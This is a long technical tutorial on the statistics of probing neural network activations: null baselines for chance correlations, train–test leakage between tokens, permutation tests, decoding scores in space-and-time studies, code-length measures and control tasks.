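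Correlations between neurons don't change this threshold either, as *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) shows for normally distributed features. Stretching or tilting the cloud of points moves the separating boundary with it. The threshold does depend on the base rate. When 90% of the labels are the same, random labels remain separable up to about 3.9 points per dimension instead of 2, and at a base rate of 1% the paper's formula gives about 19. A probe on 4,096 neurons could then perfectly classify almost 80,000 texts, about 800 of them positive, even if the positives were chosen at random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore even weaker evidence for a rare concept than for a common one.

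### Searching many neurons

Chance correlations are smaller when the search is limited to single neurons. On 300 inputs, the best of 4,096 independent, irrelevant neurons typically reaches an |r| of about 0.22, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary one. A correlation of 0.22 would have a p-value of about 0.0001 if only one neuron had been tested.

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derives an approximate ceiling for the best of p irrelevant variables:

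highest |r| ≈ √(1 − p^(−2/(n − 2)))

This gives 0.23 for the same search. The ceiling applies however the neurons are distributed and however strongly they correlate, as long as p is large and the label is normally distributed. Correlation lowers the typical maximum, because 4,096 near-copies of one neuron are effectively one attempt.

Searching more neurons raises the highest chance correlation slowly. Searching 32 layers instead of one increases the number of candidates to 131,072 but raises that correlation only from 0.22 to about 0.26. Adding inputs has a much larger effect, and lowers it. The table shows the baselines for 4,096 independent, irrelevant neurons. The middle column assumes that the labels come from fair coin flips.

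| Inputs | Expected in-sample R² | Random labellings a probe can separate | Typical best \|r\| of one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 8,194 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0% | 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 0.01 | 0% | 0.006 |

The last column can be far too low for sparse features and rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 3 of 300 inputs, and each of 4,096 sparse-autoencoder features is active on exactly one input. About 41 of these features will be active on one of the concept's three inputs by chance alone, and each will correlate at 0.58 with the concept.

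Some researchers choose a handful of neurons and then fit a probe to those. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, study the highest correlation that any s of p irrelevant variables can reach together. Their large-sample approximation gives about 0.33 for the best ten of 4,096 independent neurons on 1,000 inputs, compared with 0.12 for the best single neuron. In their simulations, making half of 1,000 variables correlate with one another at 0.8 changed the distribution only a little. In a genetics example with 90 people, a standard method selected 25 of 47,292 gene-expression measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the refitted model's predictions correlated 0.92 with the actual values. Fan and colleagues compare this figure with the best that any 25 of the measurements could achieve for an unrelated gene, rather than with zero.

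### Comparing two directions

Researchers also compare directions with each other. For example, they might find a cosine of 0.10 between a direction for sentiment and one for politeness, and conclude that the model relates the two. The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. For two random directions in d dimensions, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 at d = 4,096. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that angles between random directions cluster around 90° and approach a normal distribution as d grows.

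By this baseline, a cosine of 0.10 is more than six standard deviations from zero, but it is still a small effect because only 1% of either direction's squared length lies along the other. Searching many directions can also produce a cosine of about this size by chance. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could plausibly contain 16,384 directions. If they were random, the closest pair should have a cosine of about 0.09, according to the extreme-value results of Cai and colleagues.

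Here correlated dimensions matter a great deal. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and the difference between two group means tends to lie in the high-variance directions even if the groups are random. The standard deviation of the cosine is then about 1/√k, with

k = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

where the variances are those along the activations' principal components, the perpendicular axes on which they are uncorrelated. If k is 100, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the cosine between sentiment and politeness is unremarkable. A safer baseline comes from shuffling both sets of labels many times and computing the cosine between the resulting directions.

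### Correcting for overfitting

The oldest correction for fitting many weights is adjusted R². *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) derives it by replacing the two variances in R² with estimates that allow for the number of fitted weights:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

For the probe with 4,096 neurons and 5,000 inputs, this adjustment turns an R² of 0.82 into 0. The adjusted value has a standard deviation of about 0.04, which rises to 0.14 with 4,200 inputs. With 4,097 or fewer, the formula doesn't work. Adjusted R² estimates how well the best possible linear weights would predict the label, while held-out R² measures how well the fitted weights predict it on new inputs. This probe's fitted weights add so much noise that its held-out R² would be about −4.5 if the activations are normally distributed.

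Held-out evaluation tests the fitted probe directly, on inputs it was not trained on. When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the inputs into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every part has served as the test set. Overfitting then lowers the score instead of raising it. The score still varies by chance. For example, the accuracy of a probe that guesses on 100 balanced test reviews has a standard deviation of five percentage points.

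Regularisation makes it easier for a probe to find a real relation in limited data. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which stops the probe from relying on large weights to fit noise. *ExplainIt!* (2019), a paper on tracing faults in time-series data, tested ridge regression on pure noise with 1,000 observations and 500 predictors, where ordinary least squares has an expected R² of 0.50. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the ridge score tended towards 0. For classification the penalty is often essential, because logistic regression has no finite best weights when the classes are separable. However, a penalised probe can still overfit, so its training score remains inflated. The penalty also affects concepts in low-variance directions most, because reading them takes large weights.

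Picking the penalty that gives the best test score can also leak information. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which trains a probe with 8,192 inputs on only 100 examples, avoids this by choosing the penalty through a second round of cross-validation inside each training set. The probe's score comes from the outer five-fold cross-validation.

### Tokens from the same text

All of these corrections assume that the inputs are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. In one demonstration of this problem, R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, responded to 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and produced more than 10,000 tokens. A logistic regression then predicted which of the 50 responses each token came from, using only the token's activation at layer 10. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which scatters the tokens of every response across all five parts, it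 was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. A random forest, another type of classifier, reached 65%.

Now suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations indicate that the model's final answer will be wrong. All tokens in a response share the same label, so a probe that can match test tokens to training tokens from the same response would score about 90%, even if a coin toss had decided which responses to call wrong. Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all tokens from a response in the same fold. A cruder alternative is to keep one token per response. Either way, the researcher has 50 independent observations, not 10,000, and each test set in five-fold cross-validation contains only ten of them.

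Dependence between tokens also distorts a single neuron's correlation with a label. If each response has m tokens and the neuron's values within a response have a correlation of ρ, n tokens carry about as much information about a response-level label as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tokens. For example, 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 480 independent ones if ρ is 0.1 and each response has 200 tokens.

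The same mistake has affected published results. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) withdraws his earlier finding that a linear probe could pick the reply a person had preferred from a pair 84.5% of the time. The probe's test rows came from the same pairs as its training rows. After he split the data by pair and fixed how he cut long conversations, accuracy fell to 61.5%. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe had an AUC close to 1.0 even in control conditions designed to be uninformative. The split had put duplicate or near-duplicate activations in both the training and test sets.

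Leakage can also push a score below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses a dataset that contains two near-identical versions of each example with opposite labels. Under a random split, a test item often has its twin in the training set, and the probe gives it the twin's label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, compared with 0.56 after splitting by example. A researcher choosing a layer by the leaky scores could easily choose the wrong one.

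In other cases, the leak makes little difference. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes on the output weights that Pythia-160M, a small language model, holds for each token in its vocabulary. For 37% of the positive test tokens, the training set contained a variant of the same word. Keeping variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5, from 0.874 to 0.841. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used probes to predict what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state of a random process. The median R² was 0.986 with a random split, where test positions lay between training positions, and 0.976 when test positions came from a different sequence. Despite this small difference, only the stricter split showed that R² fell steadily as one process's parameter increased.

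Choosing the group takes judgement. Splitting by response is not enough if several responses answer the same question, and splitting by question may not be enough if many questions share a template. The confidence interval should use the same groups. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) splits by question and calculates its intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single answers.

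A grouped split does not remove artefacts that correlate with the label in both the training and test data. Kirin had also trained a nonlinear evaluator that took both replies as input, and had always tested it with the preferred reply first. It scored 94.9% in that order but 19.2% when he swapped the replies, because it had learned to favour whichever came first. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 64.7%.

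### Shuffling the labels

When no formula exists for the null baseline, a permutation test can estimate it. The researcher reruns the whole analysis, including the choice of penalty, a few hundred times, reshuffling the labels each time. The p-value is the share of runs, including the original, that score at least as high as the original. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used 200 shuffles per layer. The smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is 1/201, or about 0.005, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing 20 layers.

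The shuffle has to preserve the dependence in the data. In the 50-response example, shuffling the labels token by token breaks the link between a response and its label. The shuffled runs then score about 50%, so the leaky 90% looks highly significant. Shuffling the labels among whole responses instead gives shuffled runs that also score about 90%, which exposes the leak. For a label that varies from token to token, such as part of speech, shuffling within each response preserves the differences between responses.

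A permutation test rules out only the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to anything in the activations. A probe that detects exclamation marks instead of sentiment will pass easily unless the researcher shuffles labels only among reviews with the same number of exclamation marks. The average score of the shuffled runs should appear next to the real score, along with the p-value.

### Correcting for a search

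The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to account for searching many neurons. It divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 4,096 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000012, and with 300 inputs a neuron must have an |r| of about 0.25 to pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass, which suits a researcher who wants a list of candidates for further tests.

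Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when neurons are correlated. A permutation test can account for the correlations if the researcher records the highest |r| across all neurons and layers in each shuffle, then compares the real maximum with those values. Fan and colleagues use a form of bootstrap for the same purpose when the search covers combinations of variables. These methods correct only for the tests the researcher counts. If she also tried three token positions and two datasets before choosing one of each, those choices are part of the search too.

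The winning neuron's observed effect size can still be too high after correction for multiple comparisons. A neuron with a true correlation of 0.15 would pass the threshold of 0.25 in only about 4% of samples of 300, and in each of those its observed correlation would be too high by at least 0.10. The score of the best of 32 layers can be inflated in the same way, even if every layer is scored on held-out data. To get an unbiased estimate, the researcher has to score the chosen neuron or layer on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

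Correcting for the number of tests cannot show that a relation reflects anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT with random weights. On 300 film reviews, several components of its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A correction should remove these weak correlations, but a probe on the same activations also reached a nontrivial accuracy in cross-validation. Random weights can pass on information about which words a review contains, so a probe that beats chance on a trained network may do no better than the same probe on an untrained one.

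## Decoding studies, which predict the concept from activations

In a decoding study, a researcher trains a probe to predict a concept from a model's activations on some inputs, then scores its predictions on others. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this design to test whether the Llama-2 language models represent where places are and when people lived. Researchers still dispute what the results mean, and much of the dispute concerns which score to use.

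### From names to a score

The study used six labelled datasets. One contained 39,585 places around the world, labelled with latitude and longitude, and another contained 37,539 historical figures, labelled with their year of death. The other four covered places in the United States, places in New York City, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through a model and saved the activation at the name's last token in every layer. They set aside part of each dataset for testing, keeping each artist's works on the same side of the split. For each layer, they fitted a ridge regression to the training names, chose the penalty by cross-validation, and predicted the labels of the test names.

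Choices made before training the probe also affect the score. Putting ten random tokens before a name lowered R², as did writing the name in capitals. Adding a full stop to a headline and reading the activation there raised R². A decoding score is therefore specific to the token position, layer and prompt used, and a low score at one position is weak evidence about the others.

In the largest model, Llama-2-70B, the linear probe for world coordinates had a held-out R² of 0.911. The typical error was therefore √(1 − 0.911), or about 30%, of the standard deviation of the coordinates. If the longitudes had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be 21 degrees, or about 1,600 km at the latitude of Milan. The probe can tell France from Japan, but this R² doesn't show that it can tell Paris from Berlin.

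### Scores for categories and for quantities

When the label is binary, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of test inputs that the probe classifies correctly. It can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on inputs with the concept + accuracy on inputs without it) / 2

When nine in ten reviews are favourable, a rule that always predicts "favourable" has an accuracy of 0.90 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50. A probe that gets 80% of each class right scores 0.80 on both, so accuracy ranks it below the useless rule.

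Unlike AUC, both scores depend on the probe's threshold. If a probe scores every review on a new website far too high, its balanced accuracy falls to 0.50, but its AUC stays the same because the order of the reviews hasn't changed. The choice between AUC and accuracy is like the one between r and held-out R². AUC suits a claim that a direction separates the classes, and accuracy suits a claim that a particular detector works.

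Rank correlation plays a similar role for continuous labels. Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, so it measures whether the probe puts the inputs in the right order. If a probe dated every historical figure a century late, its rank correlation would stay the same but its R² would fall. Gurnee and Tegmark also report a proximity error, the share of names whose predictions land closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. They prefer this measure for single predictions because a 500 km error matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

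Proximity error and rank correlation diverged when probes were tested on a type of item, such as films, that had been left out of their training. For the entertainment dataset, the proximity error in Llama-2-70B rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation stayed high. The likely reason is that types of work are unevenly spread over time, so a probe that has never seen a film may put films in the right order but date them all too early. In that case, the activations carry information about the order of release dates that also applies to films, but the probe's method of converting it into years doesn't work for them.

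### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to a few principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They took this as further evidence that the model explicitly represents space and time, with the extra components needed to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years.

Some of the gap between R² and the rank correlation is arithmetic, because held-out R² cannot exceed the square of Pearson's correlation. If predictions and labels are roughly normal, a rank correlation of 0.70 allows an R² of at most about 0.51, even when the predictions are perfectly scaled. The fair comparison is between R² and the square of a correlation, and only the remaining gap can support their reading.

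They also raised a more serious objection. A model might have a separate direction for each country and no map. A probe could then add up these directions, weighting each by its country's longitude, and place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned the geography from its labels. To test this, they left a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the training data and tested the probes on the missing block. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70B, along with the R² of a linear probe and of a nonlinear one, a neural network with 256 hidden neurons.

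| Dataset | R², linear | R², nonlinear | Proximity error, block in training data | Proximity error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

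Leaving a century out of the probes' training data barely affected the predicted dates, but leaving out a country more than doubled the error for places. The probes still put missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others, though not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, since features for larger regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

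Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reanalysed the same places and historical figures using static word vectors, which give each word 300 fixed numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The average vector of the words in a name predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57. The Llama-2 probes reached 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates.

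Barenholtz then subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true coordinates and correlated what was left, which shows how well a probe orders places within a country. Predictions based only on the country would score 0 on this measure, but their overall R² would be 0.85 if 85% of the variance in longitude lay between countries. Every representation did poorly within countries and within centuries, including the activations of Llama-2-7B. The language models' advantage over word vectors came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Static vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles closed most of the remaining gap and matched Llama-2-7B on year of death.

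The low within-country correlation weakens the case that the model represents a continuous map, but it doesn't show that the model represents only a list of countries. Places within one country cover a small range of longitudes, which lowers the correlation. A continuous map with errors of 1,600 km would also order French towns badly. The results support the claim that the activations are informative about location at the scale of countries. A researcher who claims finer detail should report the within-country error in kilometres alongside the within-country correlation.

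### Many successes at modest accuracy

Studies that test many datasets can also count the probes that succeed or average how well they do. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did both for 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average activation for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. In the main test, they fitted the probe to 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 datasets of the BLiMP benchmark. Each dataset contrasts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences on one point of grammar, as in "these dogs like" and "these dogs likes".

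They repeated the procedure 100 times with different training samples, and again with shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the difference averaged at least five percentage points. Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%) for Pythia-14M, the smallest model, and on 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. For every other model, they succeeded on at least 27.

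The 94% success rate is the share of probes that succeeded, not their accuracy. In five of the strongest models, the successful English probes had an average accuracy of only 66.6%. With balanced classes, that is about as accurate as the unit discussed earlier, which had d = 0.873 and a correlation of 0.40 with the label. So in large models the grammatical signal appears across most kinds of violation, but it predicts poorly whether any one sentence is grammatical.

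The success rate also depends heavily on the five-point margin. With 100 runs on each side, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the margin excludes weak effects more than the significance test does. Li and Kim chose five points because the accuracy of probes read just before the violation, where there is nothing ungrammatical to detect, differed from the accuracy with shuffled labels by less than three points. The margin makes false positives unlikely, but a probe with 56% accuracy still counts the same as one with 90%. A plot of the accuracies for all 67 datasets would show the difference.

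The two summaries gave different results for where in the sentence the signal is stronger. For 40 of the datasets, Li and Kim compared probes at the word where the sentence becomes ungrammatical with probes at the final punctuation mark. More probes succeeded at the punctuation mark, but the successful probes were more accurate on average at the word. Each average covers a different set of probes, so many marginal successes at the punctuation mark could have lowered the average there.

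Success rate and accuracy also give different impressions of how general the signal is. Excluding probes tested on the kind of violation they were trained on lowered the success rate by only 4 points at the word and 2 at the punctuation mark. But those probes were 14 points more accurate at the word, and nearly 7 at the punctuation mark, than probes tested on a different kind. Part of the signal seems to be general, but a sizeable part seems specific to each kind of violation, and the success rate alone would hide the specific part.

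A third score is the share of sentence pairs in which the probe scores the grammatical sentence higher. The two sentences share most of their words, and anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out. On this measure, probes did up to 13.4 points worse than the models' own sentence probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. With a fixed threshold, the probes generally did worse than the probabilities. It therefore depends on the score whether activations reveal more grammatical knowledge than the model's output does.

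Sentence probability doesn't seem to explain the probes' success. When Li and Kim trained the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points.

### Code length and usable information

Accuracy doesn't reflect how much probability a probe gives its chosen label. Suppose two probes each classify 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, but the first always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 and the second always gives it 0.999. The log loss in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the true label, adds up to 469 bits for the first probe and 998 for the second. Giving each of the two labels a probability of 0.5 would add up to 1,000 bits, so the second probe is barely better than guessing on this measure because it is so confident when it is wrong.

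In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) turn this loss into a measure of how hard the probe was to learn. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and who wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If both already had the trained probe, the number of bits needed would be the total log loss. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

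Their online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, using log₂K bits for each label if there are K classes. Both parties train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far:

online code length = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(labels in block | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. In their experiments it was 0.1% of the data, and the later blocks grew until they covered everything. The code is short if the probe learns to predict well from few examples. A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

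variational code length = KL(β‖α) + expected log loss

The term KL(β‖α) measures how much the learned distribution over weights, β, differs from a distribution α fixed in advance. Weights that must be specified very precisely take more bits to encode.

They tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 950,000 training tokens labelled with parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word type an arbitrary tag, so that the probe could succeed only by memorising words. Encoding every tag with the same number of bits would take about 5,100 kilobits.

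| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, arbitrary tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags than for parts of speech, but the code for the arbitrary tags was much longer. Layer 0 represents each word without its context. The word alone determines its arbitrary tag but not always its part of speech, since "walk" can be a noun or a verb. The high accuracy therefore reflects information that layer 0 does contain, so Voita and Titov's conclusion that accuracy is wrong here seems too strong. The longer code shows that the probe had to learn the arbitrary tags more or less word by word. Accuracy is enough to support a claim that the tags are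 recoverable, but code length is the better measure for a claim that the activations organise words by part of speech.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight of ten probe designs, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, which differed by less than 0.2 points, but not their ranking by code length.

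The two codes don't always agree. On a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code for layer 2 was shorter for the trained ELMo than for a version with random weights above layer 0 (55 versus 65 kilobits), but the variational code was slightly longer (56.8 versus 54.3). Code lengths also depend on the amount of data, because the bits needed to learn the probe are spread over more labels in a larger dataset. They are therefore comparable only when they come from the same dataset and the same type of code.

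Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the choice of probe into the definition of information itself. Let V be the set of probes that a researcher allows. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any probe in V can reach when predicting the label Y from the activation X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

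I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Usable information is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible probe. If V contains only linear probes with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is R² multiplied by the variance of the label, up to a constant factor. Pohl and colleagues' log-loss estimate of sensitivity is usable information divided by the entropy of the label. So R² and log loss are the same kind of score for different types of label.

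Under this definition, activations can have more usable information than the input text, even though they can't contain more information in total. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any. A network can do something similar, so a linear probe may be able to predict sentiment from layer 20 when it could not from the raw text. If usable information rises from one layer to the next for the same kind of probe, the increase is evidence of what the network has computed.

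### Linear probes and what they miss

The encryption example is also a reason to restrict V. A large neural network probe might do the decrypting itself, and its success would then be more evidence about the probe than about the activations. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, which a single later neuron could also compute, and it gives the researcher a direction to use in later experiments.

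Activations may hold information in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Suppose two neurons each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and a review is favourable when they agree. Their product gives the label exactly, but no weighted sum of them correlates with it, so the best linear R² is 0. A linear boundary can still classify three of the four combinations correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. The network's next layer could compute the product with a few neurons, so the information is available to the network even though the linear R² is 0. In the terms of *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), such an activation has high total information about the label but low usable information for a linear regression probe.

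The R² of a linear probe can depend on how the researcher encodes the label. Longitude is a realistic example, because 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are neighbours on the globe but lie at opposite ends of the scale. Suppose a network placed cities on a circle, with one unit for the sine of the longitude and one for the cosine. If the cities were spread evenly around the world, a linear probe for degrees of longitude would have an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61, while a linear probe for the sine and cosine would have an R² of 1. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) finds that the embeddings of some commercial text models correlate with location but seem to represent longitude nonlinearly.

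The usual way to test whether a concept is represented linearly is to compare a linear probe with a more flexible one. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that space and time are linearly represented, or at least linearly decodable, because a nonlinear probe improved R² so little. But for world places, the increase from 0.911 to 0.926 removes about 17% of the squared error left by the linear probe. The linear part is clearly much larger, but there may also be a real nonlinear part.

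A nonlinear probe can also score lower than a linear one. In Llama-2-7B, R² for headlines was 0.564 with the linear probe and 0.467 with the nonlinear one. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the set of allowed probes can never raise the lowest achievable loss. A network with 256 hidden neurons can reproduce a linear probe almost exactly, so its lower score must come from overfitting or incomplete training, and isn't evidence that nonlinear information is missing. Both scores are lower bounds on how well the concept can be predicted from the activations, and the higher score is the tighter bound.

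### Probes trained without the concept

A flexible probe may find information that a linear one misses, but neither shows which feature of the input it relies on. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show how well a linear probe can perform while relying on the wrong features. They trained probes on ResNet50, an image classifier, for 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each probe. Every probe classified its training data perfectly, as expected with so few images.

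In one study, researchers trained an ordinary probe to detect a concept, such as horses. They ran it on images without horses and collected the false positives. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other horseless images, so its training data contained no horses. On real test images, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%. The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for two related concepts, sink and toilet.

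Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as grass behind the horse. Their procedure can't quite show this, because it selects images that score highly on the first probe's direction, which pushes the second direction towards the first whatever features the images contain. Some of the false positives may also show animals with manes and long legs, which are fair though not conclusive evidence of a horse. The 74% accuracy is a firmer result. If a probe can reach it without any examples of the concept, an accuracy of 81% is weak evidence that a direction represents horses in particular.

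They propose three further measures. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been swapped for random ones. The segmentation score divides an image into regions, calculates how much each contributes to the probe's output, and gives the share of positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline:

segmentation score = positive contributions inside the outline / all positive contributions

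Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's direction v responds to a change that leaves the object in place, such as a new background or a horizontal flip. If Δz is the resulting change in the activation and v has length 1,

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

The table compares five probes on these measures. "Difference of means" is the mass-mean direction. The segmentation probe learns to match the outline of the object, and pooled probes give each feature the same weight everywhere in the image.

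| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Ordinary classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The ordinary classifier scores 20 points higher than the segmentation probe on accuracy but 4 points lower on hard accuracy, so a researcher who wants a direction for the object itself would choose a different probe depending on the measure. None of the probes does well on hard accuracy, for which chance is 0.5. Some of the drop may occur because the edited images, such as a horse pasted into a kitchen, are unlike anything in the network's training data.

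The other two measures, segmentation and robustness, need null baselines. A probe whose positive contributions were spread evenly over the image would have a segmentation score equal to the share of the image that the object fills, so 0.161 could be good for a cat and poor for a building. Because the activations have about 100,000 dimensions, a random direction would have a robustness score of about 0.997. The ordinary classifier scores 0.938, so a new background affects its direction far more than it would affect a random one. Robustness is useful for comparing probes that detect the object about equally well, but a high value on its own is not evidence of alignment.

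### What high and low scores support

A high score on properly separated test data supports the claim that this kind of probe can recover the label from these activations, on inputs like those in the test set. How strong a claim it supports depends on the measure, since a high AUC is evidence that the probe separates the classes, while a high R² is evidence that it predicts values over the label's full range. The within-country analysis shows that even a probe with a very high R² may not predict small differences well. No decoding score can show that the probe's direction stands for the concept rather than something correlated with it, or that the network uses the direction.

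A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent, nonlinear, stored at another token or too weak for the amount of training data. Comparing models can rule out some of these explanations. For places in New York City, the linear R² was 0.219 in Llama-2-7B and 0.359 in Llama-2-70B with the same names and labels, so the labels were at least somewhat more predictable than the smaller model's score suggests. A researcher can also plot the score against the number of training examples. If the curve is still rising at the largest sample, more data could raise the score further. She can also test the probe by adding an artificial signal of known strength to the activations. If the probe reliably detects a signal that would give an R² of 0.05 but finds nothing for the concept, she can reasonably claim that any linear signal for the concept at that layer and token is weaker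 than that.

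## Control comparisons for selectivity, confounds and training

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, the language model from the code-length experiments, assigns parts of speech to words with 97.2% accuracy. The network may compute parts of speech from context, but there are other possible explanations for the score. The probe may have memorised a tag for each word, or most words may have only one possible tag, in which case any record of the word would be enough. A probe on an untrained network might also do about as well. For each of these rival explanations, a researcher can build a null baseline in which that explanation holds and the claim about context doesn't. Beating one baseline doesn't rule out the other explanations.

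### Arbitrary labels for each word

To find out how much of a score could come from memorising words, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on arbitrary tags of the kind that Voita and Titov also used. In this control task, each distinct word, or word type, keeps one random tag wherever it occurs. They drew the tags from the 45 in the Penn Treebank, a labelled corpus of English, at the rates at which they occur there. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with the real tags and with the arbitrary ones:

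control-task selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on arbitrary tags

Even a lookup table that stored the arbitrary tag of every training word would score below 100%, because some test words never occur in the training data. If 3% of test tokens were new words and the most common tag covered 13% of tokens, a table that assigned that tag to every new word would score 97.4%.

The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo. A "narrow" linear probe can use only 10 weighted sums of the activation, and a narrow neural network has 10 hidden neurons instead of 1,000.

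| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, narrow | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, narrow | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The five probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but their selectivity ranges from 4.2 to 33.0 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the neural network probes then in common use were far larger than the task required, since cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random entries during training, was the most popular way to constrain such probes, but it did not help. It lowered the selectivity of the network with one hidden layer from 4.5 to 4.1.

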